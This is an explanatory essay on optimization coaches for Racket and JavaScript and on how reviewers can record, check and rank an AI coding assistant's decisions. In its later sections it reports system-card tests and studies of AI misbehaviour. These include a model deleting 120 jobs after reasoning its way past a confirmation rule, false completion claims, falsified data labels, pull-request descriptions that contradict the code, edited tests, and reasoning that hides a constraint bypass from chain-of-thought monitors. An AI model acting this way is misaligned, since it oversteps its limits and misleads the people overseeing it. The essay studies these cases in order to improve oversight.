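The coach also multiplies the badness of each remaining near miss by the share of running time spent in the surrounding function. A near miss with a badness of 4 in a function that takes half the time scores 2, while one with a badness of 6 in a function that takes a tenth of the time scores 0.6. On pseudoknot, a program that computes the shape of a nucleic acid, profiling removed 40 failures and left two recommendations. Applying one made the program 1.03 times as fast, but applying the other slowed it to 0.95 times its earlier speed.

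St-Amour tested the new version on 11 programs, including the earlier seven, and undid any change that slowed a program down. All but one became faster, by factors of 1.03 to 2.75. Six of them also had expert versions, and following the coach usually gave about half the improvement that the expert had achieved. No program needed more than 28 changed lines. The outcome of each recommendation gives a less favourable picture, mainly because of the ray tracer:

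| Effect of following the recommendation | Ray tracer | Other ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 2 | 23 |
| Slower | 0 | 1 |
| No measurable change | 12 | 5 |
| Undesirable, because it would break intended behaviour | 30 | 0 |

Only two of the 44 recommendations for the ray tracer were useful. The undesirable ones would have made it accept only floats, breaking programs that pass it other numbers. The coach prunes recommendations by how close an optimisation came to succeeding, which doesn't show whether a loose type is an oversight or a deliberate part of the interface. The earlier claim of no false positives therefore doesn't hold beyond the five small benchmarks. St-Amour notes that a programmer can quickly dismiss an undesirable recommendation, but that large numbers of them are a concern.

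The only results from an outside user come from two of the 11 programs. John-Paul Verkamp wrote both programs, which generate random textures for images, and asked for help on Racket's mailing list because they were slow. He applied the coach's advice himself, which made them 2.26 and 1.53 times as fast. So someone other than the designers could use the tool successfully, though the mailing list discussion may have helped him too.

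St-Amour also tried adding warnings about operations with hidden inefficiencies, such as exact fractions, which can take up more and more memory as a calculation goes on. Programmers often use these operations deliberately, so the warnings produced many false positives, and profiling only partly solved the problem. The warnings remain available as an option, mostly for people auditing programs where speed is critical. Auditors may tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anything, but routine users probably won't.

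St-Amour's *Optimization Coach*, the tool's current documentation, still describes profiling as optional. Programmers who supply a profile get recommendations only for functions that significantly affect running time, but the recommendations are more aggressive. For example, the coach may suggest replacing a convenient data structure with a faster but more basic one. A "Show More" button displays reports for all functions that the coach normally shows only for the time-consuming ones.

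### A coach for JavaScript

*Optimization Coaching for JavaScript* (St-Amour and Guo, 2015) applied the approach to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. SpiderMonkey compiles code while the program is running and reserves its heaviest optimisations for functions that have run many times. It may compile the same function repeatedly as it collects more information about the kinds of data the function receives, and each compiled version can have different near misses.

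One example is a program that stores data in a tree. A JavaScript object can hold a property itself or get it from a shared object called its prototype. In this program, the property for the root of the tree starts on the prototype, and the tree gets its own when the program first inserts something. Code that reads the property therefore has to allow for both places, which is slow. The coach recommends always keeping the property in the same place, for example by setting it on each tree as soon as the program creates the tree. The compiler couldn't make this change itself, because other code might depend on the property being on the prototype.

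The compiler fails to optimize the code that reads the property, but the programmer has to edit the constructor, the code that creates the object, which may be far away. The coach uses rules of thumb to decide where to direct the programmer. If only one type of object reaches the slow operation, the coach points to that type's constructor. If an operation that sets a property receives some objects that already have that property and some that don't, the coach points to the operation.

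St-Amour and Guo also added merging for near misses that need similar fixes, involve the same constructor, or are identical and come from repeated compilations. The badness of a merged report is the sum of the badness of its parts, so an edit that solves several problems moves up the ranking.

They also needed a new pruning rule, because SpiderMonkey tries a series of strategies for each operation, from the fastest to the most general, until one works. Reporting every failed strategy would overwhelm the programmer. The fastest strategies can't apply to code that handles several types of object by design, so the coach counts such code as a success if SpiderMonkey used the best strategy available for several types.

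### Ranking by time and showing five reports

The JavaScript coach calculates the badness of an individual near miss entirely from a profile, as the fraction of the program's running time spent in the compiled version of the function that contains the near miss. Measuring each version separately matters because a function may take up a lot of time overall even if the version with the problem ran only briefly before SpiderMonkey replaced it. The coach then shows the five reports with the highest badness and hides the rest. St-Amour and Guo found five effective in practice but don't report testing other limits.

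Time is a better guide than the number of failures, but like LLVM's hotness, it doesn't measure how much a fix would save. It also depends on the data the program processed during profiling, so the coach can miss a problem that only arises with other data. Showing only the top five keeps the report short, but the ranking is relative, so all five may be unimportant. For NavierStokes, a program that simulates fluids, the coach made only one recommendation, and following it made no noticeable difference because the code involved took up little of the running time.

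St-Amour and Guo evaluated the coach on eight programs from Octane, a set of JavaScript benchmarks. They ran it once per program and again followed the advice themselves. Six of the programs became 1.02 to 1.17 times as fast in SpiderMonkey, with at most 42 lines changed in each. The same changes also sped up two programs in Chrome's V8 engine and three in WebKit's JavaScriptCore, but made one significantly slower in JavaScriptCore. Browser developers had already tuned their engines for these benchmarks, so the researchers suspect that ordinary programs could gain more.

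Individual recommendations had the following effects in SpiderMonkey:

| Effect | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Faster | 17 |
| Slower | 1 |
| No measurable change | 4 |
| No clear course of action | 12 |

(These add up to 34, although the paper's text gives a total of 35.) Half the recommendations helped, even though each program's report had at most five items. Some of the useful ones had drawbacks. One recommendation for a program called DeltaBlue was to copy a shared method into several places. This made the program slightly faster but could make it harder to maintain, so only the programmer can decide whether it is worthwhile.

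Recommendations were hardest to act on in the two largest programs, PdfJS, a PDF reader with 33,053 lines, and Box2D, a physics simulator with 10,970. The researchers couldn't act on seven of the ten recommendations for these programs, compared with five of 24 for the six smaller ones. They attributed this to their own unfamiliarity with the two large programs and thought that people who know the code might do better. If they are right, a short ranked list isn't enough for reviewers who don't know the code, which is often the case when an AI wrote it.

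## Recording an assistant's decisions, and whether the record can be believed

AI coding assistants don't keep a log of decisions like the one an optimization coach reads, so a report on their work has to be based on some other record. The available records differ in what they capture and how much a reviewer can trust them.

### Where the comparison with compilers breaks

A compiler's developers write the code that makes its decisions. Racket's inliner, for example, compares a function's size with the remaining fuel, and a developer can add a log message at that point in the code. The message records the same numbers the compiler compared, so it contains the actual reason for the decision.

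A language model has no line of code that decides what happens after the third failed upload. It writes a program one small piece of text at a time, and it may settle the question by writing an instruction that deletes the file, without ever comparing deletion with putting the file in a queue. Developers therefore have nowhere to put the log message, and no complete list of decision points to check a record against. St-Amour and colleagues had to choose which of the compiler's failures were worth logging, but they chose from a known set. With an assistant, somebody has to read the code or the session and judge whether a choice occurred.

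The comparison also fails because a correct result means something different in each case. An optimised program can be checked against the original, but a developer asks an assistant to change a program so that it behaves differently. Comparing the program before and after can show that its behaviour changed, but not which changes the developer wanted.

### Four kinds of record

There are four main ways to get a record of an assistant's decisions. In the upload example, they would produce roughly the following:

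| Record | What it might contain about the discarded upload | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The edit that added the deletion, and the tests that ran afterwards | No reasons or alternatives |
| The model's stated reasoning | A remark that a queue would take too long to build | The remark may be missing, or may not be the real cause |
| Notes made during the work | An entry with the options and the choice | The model has to recognise that it made a decision |
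| Reconstruction from the diff | A plausible reason for discarding files | The reason may be invented |

### Logs of actions and authorship

GitHub's Copilot coding agent works in the background and then asks for a review. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, the agent's session logs contain its internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check the result. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* that every commit message from the agent would include a permanent link to the log. Each commit also lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

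The link adds almost no work until a reviewer opens it and has to search the whole session. Some entries have nothing to do with the code. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) describes new entries for setup steps, such as copying the repository and starting a firewall. These help someone waiting for the agent to begin, but not someone reviewing the result. Zheng, a developer who has managed coding agents for over a year, complains in the essay *Make the agent show its work* that such logs cover everything an agent did but not the alternatives it rejected. The log would include the edit that discards failed uploads but would not mark it as a choice.

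Other records cover authorship. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of an open format for recording which lines of code AI wrote. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel, git-ai and Google's coding agent Jules among the format's supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports that by April the consultancy had seen early interest from teams that wanted to trace AI-written changes.

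An Agent Trace record must identify the files and line ranges it covers. It can also give the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the model, and a link to the conversation that produced the lines. To find out where a line came from, a developer looks up the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit, and finds the range that includes the line. Cursor hasn't settled how to preserve records when developers merge or rearrange commits, as they often do.

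Agent Trace has no dedicated field for decisions or reasons, and even the link to the conversation is optional. An LLVM remark, by contrast, must include a name for what the compiler found, such as UnsafeDep. A tool could store decisions in Agent Trace's free-form metadata field, but other tools would have no standard way to interpret them. For the upload code, the record would show that an AI model wrote the lines. Few reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey considered that the most useful thing to know.

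### Stated reasoning and notes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, can contain decisions that appear nowhere else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from a test. The model had received a reminder to get the user's confirmation in the current turn before deleting any data. In its private reasoning, it quoted the reminder and decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough. It then deleted 120 jobs without asking the user. A log of actions would show the deletion, but only the reasoning shows that the model had noticed the rule and found a reason not to follow it.

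Reasoning of this kind is long and unstructured, so some developers want agents to keep a separate record of decisions. softwareguru proposes a template that lists the goal of the change, each decision ("chose X over Y because..."), the assumptions behind it, and the areas of code most at risk from side effects. The agent would put the completed template in the commit message, because a separate file could become outdated as the code changes. softwareguru expects this to speed up reviews and help engineers trace failures, but offers no test of either claim.

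When a decision is recorded affects how reliable the record is. For now, softwareguru considers it realistic to have the model summarise the session once, when the developer commits the code, but warns that a model describing its reasoning afterwards can invent parts of it or tidy it up. Recording decisions as they happen would be better, but softwareguru thinks most coding agents lack the infrastructure for it.

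Zheng has built a prototype that prompts an agent, after every few events, to review them and judge whether it has made a decision. If it has, the prototype combines the events into a single entry that the user can question. In a demonstration with an agent that recommends wine, the prototype combined eight events into one decision to choose a Côtes du Rhône over two other wines. Each entry has a confidence score and a label showing whether the agent stated the decision or the prototype inferred it. The label is useful because inferred decisions deserve more suspicion.

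Zheng hasn't yet tried the prototype in a real application or measured the cost of the extra requests to the model. The prototype also depends on the agent recognising its own decisions. An agent that routinely discards files might review its last few steps and report no decisions.

### Reconstructing decisions from the result

CopilotLens, the prototype described in *Beyond Autocomplete*, uses an AI model to analyse the output of Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, once the agent has finished a task. The agent doesn't need to keep any record. At the first level of explanation, a side panel lists each changed file with a short summary of the change and its purpose. Clicking a summary takes the developer to the code.

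The second level appears only when the developer asks about a particular change. CopilotLens then compares the change with the rest of the project and gives three kinds of explanation:

- Codebase influences are existing functions, classes or documents that probably guided the agent, each with a link to the source.
- Coding conventions are the naming habits and design patterns that the new code follows.
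- Alternative implementations are other ways to write the code, with their advantages and drawbacks.

For practical reasons, CopilotLens uses only the finished code, which lets it work with any model. Methods that look inside a model usually need access that companies don't give for their best models. They can also slow the work down, and they tend to explain individual pieces of text rather than a developer's larger goals.

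But finished code is weak evidence of how an agent reached it. If the new upload code resembles an existing download function, CopilotLens might list that function as an influence even though the agent never opened it. The tool also generates its alternatives after the fact, so they might include none that the agent considered. In the cattrs task, the agent's first plan didn't appear in the finished code, so CopilotLens could not have reliably reported it.

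These explanations could still help a reviewer. Someone who sees that a queue was possible can object to discarding the file, whether or not the agent considered one. But it would be misleading to present the explanation as the agent's "thought process", as the designers do. They left testing CopilotLens with developers to later work.

### How often descriptions contradict the code

Most reviewers rely on the pull request's description, which coding agents usually write themselves. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often these descriptions conflict with the code. They analysed 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from public projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred. Each pull request received a similarity score:

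$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and $s_t$ whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A description that claims new tests when no test file changed gets a low $s_f$. The researchers classed pull requests that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent, and found 406 of them (1.7%).

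The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers also classified 600 pull requests by hand, and the precision and recall they report imply that 42 of these had clearly misleading descriptions. The score caught 23 of them and wrongly flagged eight others. Of the 569 descriptions it cleared, 19 (about 3%) were clearly misleading. If the same share of cleared descriptions were misleading across the whole dataset, the overall rate would be between 4% and 5%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a random sample.

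The rates also differed greatly between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Accepted if inconsistent | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

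Overall, developers accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so the overall rates don't show that reviewers notice misleading descriptions and reject the code. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and developers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

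Many of Copilot's inconsistent pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). If an agent announced a change but never made it, a developer would have had nothing to accept. Inconsistency was still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the study is observational, so something else, such as a task too hard for the agent, could have caused both the poor description and the rejection.

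Accepted pull requests that were inconsistent took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but this is waiting time rather than work. The inconsistent pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments.

The researchers also classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were at least partly wrong. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% used generic or placeholder text. In refactoring work, where reviewers expect no change in behaviour, the most common fault was leaving out significant changes (40.5%).

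This kind of measurement would usually miss a silent decision. The description "uploads now retry after a network failure" would match the upload code in length, kind of file and type of task, so it would score well even though it doesn't mention the discarded files. A low rate of inconsistency therefore doesn't show that agents report their decisions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* found a large gap between agents' records and their reports, which suggests that omission is much more common than contradiction.

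### Companies' tests of their own models

AI companies also test whether their models misreport their work, and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models given coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty wrote final messages that misrepresented what they had done, checked or had access to. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions against deception that its products include, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

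OpenAI also took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and had each model write a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. An AI monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. Typical examples are overstating confidence and claiming too much success. The figures also include careless actions and other misbehaviour, so they aren't rates of false reporting.

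Anthropic ran about 3,200 automated investigations of each model, in which one AI system set up situations and another scored the model's behaviour. Three of the scores directly concern reports. "False completion claims" covers work that the model wrongly describes as complete, successful or verified. "Important omissions" covers facts that the user would clearly want to know, which is close to the idea of a silent decision. "Failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior" covers omissions about the model's own earlier actions. Anthropic found large improvements in Opus 5 on both kinds of omission.

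A confident tone is still poor evidence, since Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It isn't safe to assume that the model has done even the easy checks. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic's examples of that earlier model falling short of a human researcher mostly involved fabrication, ignored instructions or corrections, and skipped easy checks.

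Both companies tested their own models and relied heavily on AI judges. Their results are good evidence that newer models misreport less often in these tests, but weak evidence of how often a reviewer will see a false report. The companies also used different tests, so their results can't show whose models are more honest.

Asking a model about its work afterwards may not correct a false report. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave the model a simulated research task. According to the system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction.

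### Reasoning that omits the real cause

A model can describe its actions accurately and still give a false account of why it took them. One way to test this is to change something about the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers shift. A second model, called a monitor, then reads the first model's reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on Astra and summarised them, along with other tests of what a monitor can detect, using a measure called g-mean²:

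$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

In the hint test, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because its TNR is 0.

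When the monitor could see only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra often wrote very little reasoning, and sometimes none, so the monitor lacked the evidence it needed. Any report based on a session log could have the same problem, because a newer model may make better decisions but record less about them.

Longer reasoning didn't always solve the problem. In one set of health questions, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently. In a set of coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into separate parts), whereas Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this wording was necessarily deliberate. Even so, a reviewer who read a summary of Astra's reasoning would learn that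 it had reorganised some code, but might never find out that it had bypassed a constraint.

Final answers can disclose more than the reasoning behind them. On the same health questions, Astra's answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. A report should therefore draw on both the reasoning and the final message, without treating either as authoritative.

Anthropic found fewer cases of "unfaithful thinking" in Opus 5 than in its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its judge flagged reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's output, so it could miss cases where the reasoning and output agree but both omit the real cause. The judge also found more reasoning that was hard for a person to follow, which makes the log less useful to a reviewer even where it is accurate.

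### Training models to admit faults

Companies could also train models to admit their own faults. OpenAI mentions such confessions, along with methods that examine a model's internal activity, as ways it might monitor its models' behavior if their reasoning becomes less informative.

Training of this kind can backfire. If reporting a shortcut lowers a model's reward, the model can raise its reward either by avoiding shortcuts or by not reporting them. OpenAI is looking for ways to train models to be easier to monitor without rewarding them for hiding information, which it considers an open problem.

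An assistant that confesses more readily also gives reviewers more work. Anthropic found that Opus 5's attempts to disclose its bad behaviour fully were sometimes over-dramatic or distracting. That didn't seem harmful in the tests, but a reviewer with twice as many pull requests as before has less patience for a long apology about a skipped check.

The larger limitation is that silent decisions often aren't mistakes, so a model trained to confess mistakes wouldn't report them. It would need training to recognise and report choices that the request left open. Zheng tried something similar on a very small scale, training a model from scratch to recommend wine and state the options it weighed, the one it chose and its confidence. The model couldn't follow instructions, and the format doesn't ensure that the stated options are the ones that affected the choice.

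### Which claims can be checked

Whether a reviewer has to take an assistant's word for something depends on the kind of claim. Ordinary software can check some claims without any help from the model:

| Claim | How software could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed only the upload code" | Compare the claim with the list of changed files | Whether the change affects other parts of the program |
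| "All tests pass" | Run the tests on the final version | Whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters |
| "I added no outside libraries" | Compare the project's list of libraries before and after | Whether the agent copied code from one |
| "I considered using a queue" | Search the session log | Whether the comparison affected the choice |
| "I discarded the files to save disk space" | No check can confirm the motive | Whether disk space was the real reason |
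| "These are all the decisions I made" | No complete list exists to compare it with | Whether the agent left something out |

Software should supply the facts in the first three rows so that the reviewer doesn't need to trust the model's account of them. The software has to check the final version of the code, because an agent may truthfully report that the tests passed and then make another edit. Gong and colleagues recommend building similar checks into the tools that create pull requests, so that the tools flag descriptions of nonexistent changes before anyone reviews them. A separate AI reviewer could compare the description with the code more flexibly, but it could also make mistakes.

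This kind of check can't establish an agent's motives, but reviewers often don't need to know them. In Stetsenko's example of the expired login token, the stated reason for the broad rule is that the login service returns inconsistent codes. A reviewer can test the service, and if the codes are inconsistent, the rule is justified even if the agent wrote it for some other reason. It therefore makes sense for a report to present reasons as arguments that the reviewer can evaluate, not as a history of what happened inside the model.

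The real cause of a decision matters more when the agent was trying to get around an obstacle. In such cases, the log of its actions can be better evidence than any explanation. If the log shows that a test failed, the agent edited the test, and the test then passed, a reviewer has good reason to look closely at the edit, even if the agent wrote that the edit made the test clearer.

Completeness is the hardest claim to check, but the diff allows a partial test. A person or an AI reviewer can search the changed code for behaviour that neither the request nor the report accounts for. This would reveal the instruction to delete the file after the third failure, even if the agent had never treated it as a decision. It would also turn up many trivial choices, such as variable names.

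## Choosing which decisions to report

Even an accurate record of an assistant's decisions usually contains more than a reviewer should have to read. Wang and colleagues write that coding agents lack a principled way to identify the points in a task where a person should have a say. Optimization coaches solved a similar problem for compilers. Their procedure is a reasonable starting point for ranking an assistant's decisions, though it doesn't determine how many to report.

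### Adapting the coach's steps

The procedure below is a proposal, not an existing tool. It follows the coach's steps in the same order but changes the test at each one, because a missed compiler optimisation only affects speed, while a coding assistant's decisions can have other consequences.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add retries to a payment client, the part of a program that sends charges to a payment company. If the connection drops after the client sends a charge, the charge may or may not have gone through. The agent's code sends it again either way, so some customers may pay twice. The agent also adds an outside library to handle retries and changes a test that used to expect an error after the first failure. It makes dozens of smaller choices too, such as how to word log messages.

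**Collecting.** A coach starts from the compiler's log. For an assistant, software or a second AI model would have to assemble a list of candidate decisions from the agent's notes, session log and diff. Each candidate needs a choice, at least one workable alternative and a place in the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* suggests making each decision small enough to understand at a glance and concrete enough to check with a test. "Handle payment failures robustly" is too vague, but "resend a charge after a lost connection" is about right.

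**Pruning.** The coach drops failures in code that the programmer didn't write, failures that the programmer probably intended, and harmless ones. The equivalents for an assistant would be:

- changes in files that tools generate automatically, such as the list of exact library versions
- choices that the request or the project's written conventions already settled
- choices that make no practical difference, such as the name of a temporary variable

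The coach also measures how close an optimisation came to happening. Similarly, an assistant could count how many facts about the project would have to change for another option to be better. Resending a charge is harmful unless the payment company recognises and ignores repeated requests. Changing that one fact would reverse the choice, so the decision stays on the list. Several facts would have to change before writing the retries in a second programming language made sense, so the choice of language can be dropped from it.

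This measure works only when the assistant chose sensibly. If an agent switched off a security check to make its retries succeed, there may be no plausible fact that supports the choice. A reviewer most needs to see indefensible choices like this one, unlike a compiler's hopeless cases, which don't interest programmers. The pruning rule should therefore drop a distant alternative only when the assistant picked the clearly better option.

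**Merging.** St-Amour and colleagues combine failures with a common cause and leave out the intermediate ones, which only pass the problem along. In the payment client, the new library might require a newer version of the programming language and change the format of error messages. The choice of library and both of its consequences belong in one item, because rejecting the library undoes all of them. But an assistant's intermediate steps can do damage themselves. If the new error format would stop the company's monitoring from detecting failed payments, the item has to include that.

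The coach's other kind of merging needs less adjustment. If the agent gave ten network calls the same 30-second limit, the report should list that decision once, with a count, and mention any call the agent treated differently.

**Ranking.** The coach ranks near misses by the number of failures involved or by running time. Neither would work here, because renaming 20 functions can be harmless, while a one-line change can charge customers twice. It would be better to rank decisions by the chance that the reviewer would want each one changed, multiplied by the loss if it isn't. Deciding how many of the ranked decisions to report also requires a cost model.

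### What a report is worth

The model uses five quantities, with all costs and losses in minutes of the reviewer's time:

- $p_i$ is the chance that the reviewer would want decision $i$ changed.
- $L_i$ is the loss if an unwanted decision stands.
- $c$ is the cost of reading one item.
- $b$ is the chance that the reviewer would catch an unwanted decision in the diff anyway.
- $d(n)$ is the chance that the reviewer acts on an unwanted decision when it is one of $n$ items in a report.

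Without a report, the expected loss from decision $i$ is $p_i L_i (1 - b)$. With one, it is $p_i L_i (1 - d(n))$, plus the reading cost. The value of a report is the difference between the two, added up over the items it contains:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, p_i L_i \,(d(n) - b) - c \,\right]$$

A report helps only if reviewers are more likely to act on an item in it than to find the same problem in the diff. Even then, it has to save more time, on average, than it takes to read.

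The reasoning for a single item goes back to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz worked on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then weighed four outcomes: helping or not helping someone who wanted it, and helping or not helping someone who didn't. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and $C$ the cost of acting when the user doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

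$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

For a report, acting means including the item. The cost of including it needlessly is $c$, and the benefit when the reviewer does want a change is $L(d - b) - c$. The threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L\,(d - b)}$$

Suppose an item takes a minute to read, and reporting it raises the chance of action from 20% to 90%. For a potential loss of ten minutes, the item is worth reporting if there is at least a 14% chance that the reviewer would object. For a loss of 600 minutes, a chance of one in 420 is enough.

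Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the user's situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive. It can fall when the user is rushed, because missing out on help then does more harm. A rushed reviewer has less time to read reports, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but is also less likely to catch the problem in the diff, which is a reason to lower it.

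LookOut decided about one offer at a time, whereas items in a report compete for attention. Adding decision $k$ as the $n$th item changes the value of the report by

$$p_k L_k\,(d(n) - b) - c - \left[d(n-1) - d(n)\right] \sum_{i \neq k} p_i L_i$$

The last term is the harm to the other items. This harm grows with their importance, so a minor item does more harm in a report about double charges than in one about log messages.

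### A worked example

Suppose pruning and merging leave 12 decisions about the payment client (all numbers here are invented). The possible double charges have a $pL$ of 60 minutes, for instance a 10% chance that the reviewer would object and a loss of 600 minutes. The new library has a $pL$ of 30 minutes, the altered test 12, and the other nine decisions 1 each.

Reading an item takes one minute, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching any unwanted decision in the diff. The chance of acting on a reported one starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points with each additional item:

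$$d(n) = 0.9 - 0.05(n - 1)$$

The middle column of values uses this formula. The last column shows what the values would be if the chance stayed at 90% for reports of any length.

| Items, most important first | Total $pL$ | $d(n)$ | Value if attention falls | Value if attention stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.85 | 56.5 | 61 |
| 3 | 102 | 0.80 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
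| 4 | 103 | 0.75 | 52.65 | 68.1 |
| 12 | 111 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 65.7 |

If the reviewer's attention falls as the report gets longer, the best report has three items. The third, the altered test, gives a net saving of only about 1.7 minutes. It saves 7.2 minutes, but it takes a minute to read and loses another 4.5 by drawing attention away from the first two items. The fourth item saves about half a minute and loses 6.1, nearly all of it through reduced attention to the other items. Reporting all 12 decisions removes most of the report's value, even though every item is true and the important ones come first.

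The best report length also depends on how well the reviewer reads the code. If the reviewer had a 60% chance of catching each problem in the diff, the best report would have two items and be worth 20.5 minutes. Reviewers can read a short change properly, which is another reason to keep its report short.

Reporting the wrong decisions can be worse than reporting slightly too many. Suppose the assistant doesn't realise that a resent charge could go through twice, and treats that decision as trivial. Going by its own estimates, it would then report the library and the altered test. That report is worth 25.3 minutes, less than half the value of the best report. Adding a fourth item to the best report loses only 5.55 minutes.

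### How quickly attention runs out

Nobody has measured $d(n)$ for reports on an assistant's decisions, and the case for a short report depends heavily on it. If attention didn't fall at all, three items would still be best in the example, but reporting all 12 would be only 2.7 minutes worse. If, in addition, the trivial items took half a minute to read instead of a minute, reporting all 12 would be best. If attention fell twice as fast as in the example, the best report would have two items.

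The closest evidence comes from informal pilot studies of Aporia, the tool that asks programmers design questions before it writes code. Too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them idle and broke their concentration. According to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, the designers settled on showing five at a time. The JavaScript optimization coach has the same limit, but probably by coincidence, since answering a question and reading a compiler's advice are different tasks.

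The model also assumes that attention falls equally for every item as the list grows. Reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found one of the planted defects more often when its file came first. Readers of a ranked list might likewise give the first item nearly full attention however many follow, in which case extra items at the end would do less harm than the example suggests.

Another simplification is that reporting a decision has no value if the reviewer accepts it. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how closely a person oversees an agent, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code. The only more common concern was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 chose. Reading about a sensible decision today may help a reviewer judge the next change, so the model somewhat undervalues items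 that don't lead to an objection. This is a reason to report important design choices even when the reviewer will probably agree with them.

### What static analysis shows about false alarms

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about likely faults. Companies have used them on a large scale for years, so they offer the best practical evidence on how developers respond to a stream of automated comments.

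*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that developers see but take no positive action on. A correct warning is also an effective false positive if the developer didn't understand it and did nothing. Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop code from compiling, and up to 10% in warnings that appear during code review.

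Reviewers at Google can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If more than 10% of the clicks on an analyser's warnings are "Not useful", the team switches the analyser off until its authors improve it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, or roughly 5% of clicks. That figure probably understates the rate of effective false positives, which by Google's definition also include warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything.

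Google set these limits after several failures with FindBugs, a tool that looks for common mistakes in Java code. In one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but didn't matter enough to fix. An accurate list of an assistant's decisions could fail in the same way.

Google later showed FindBugs warnings in code review but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool. In the model's terms, the chance of acting on an item depends on earlier reports as well as the length of the current one. The other reason was that developers could adjust the filters, so different people saw different results. Letting each reader choose how many decisions to see, as LLVM's developers proposed for remarks, has the same drawback, because an author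 and a reviewer could discuss the same change while looking at different lists.

When people complain about a warning, rewording it can be better than removing it. One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone reported the check as wrong, but it was right every time. The developers didn't know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added that fact to the message, and the complaints stopped. If reviewers keep dismissing an item about re-sent charges, the wording may be the problem. It might not mention, for example, that customers could pay twice.

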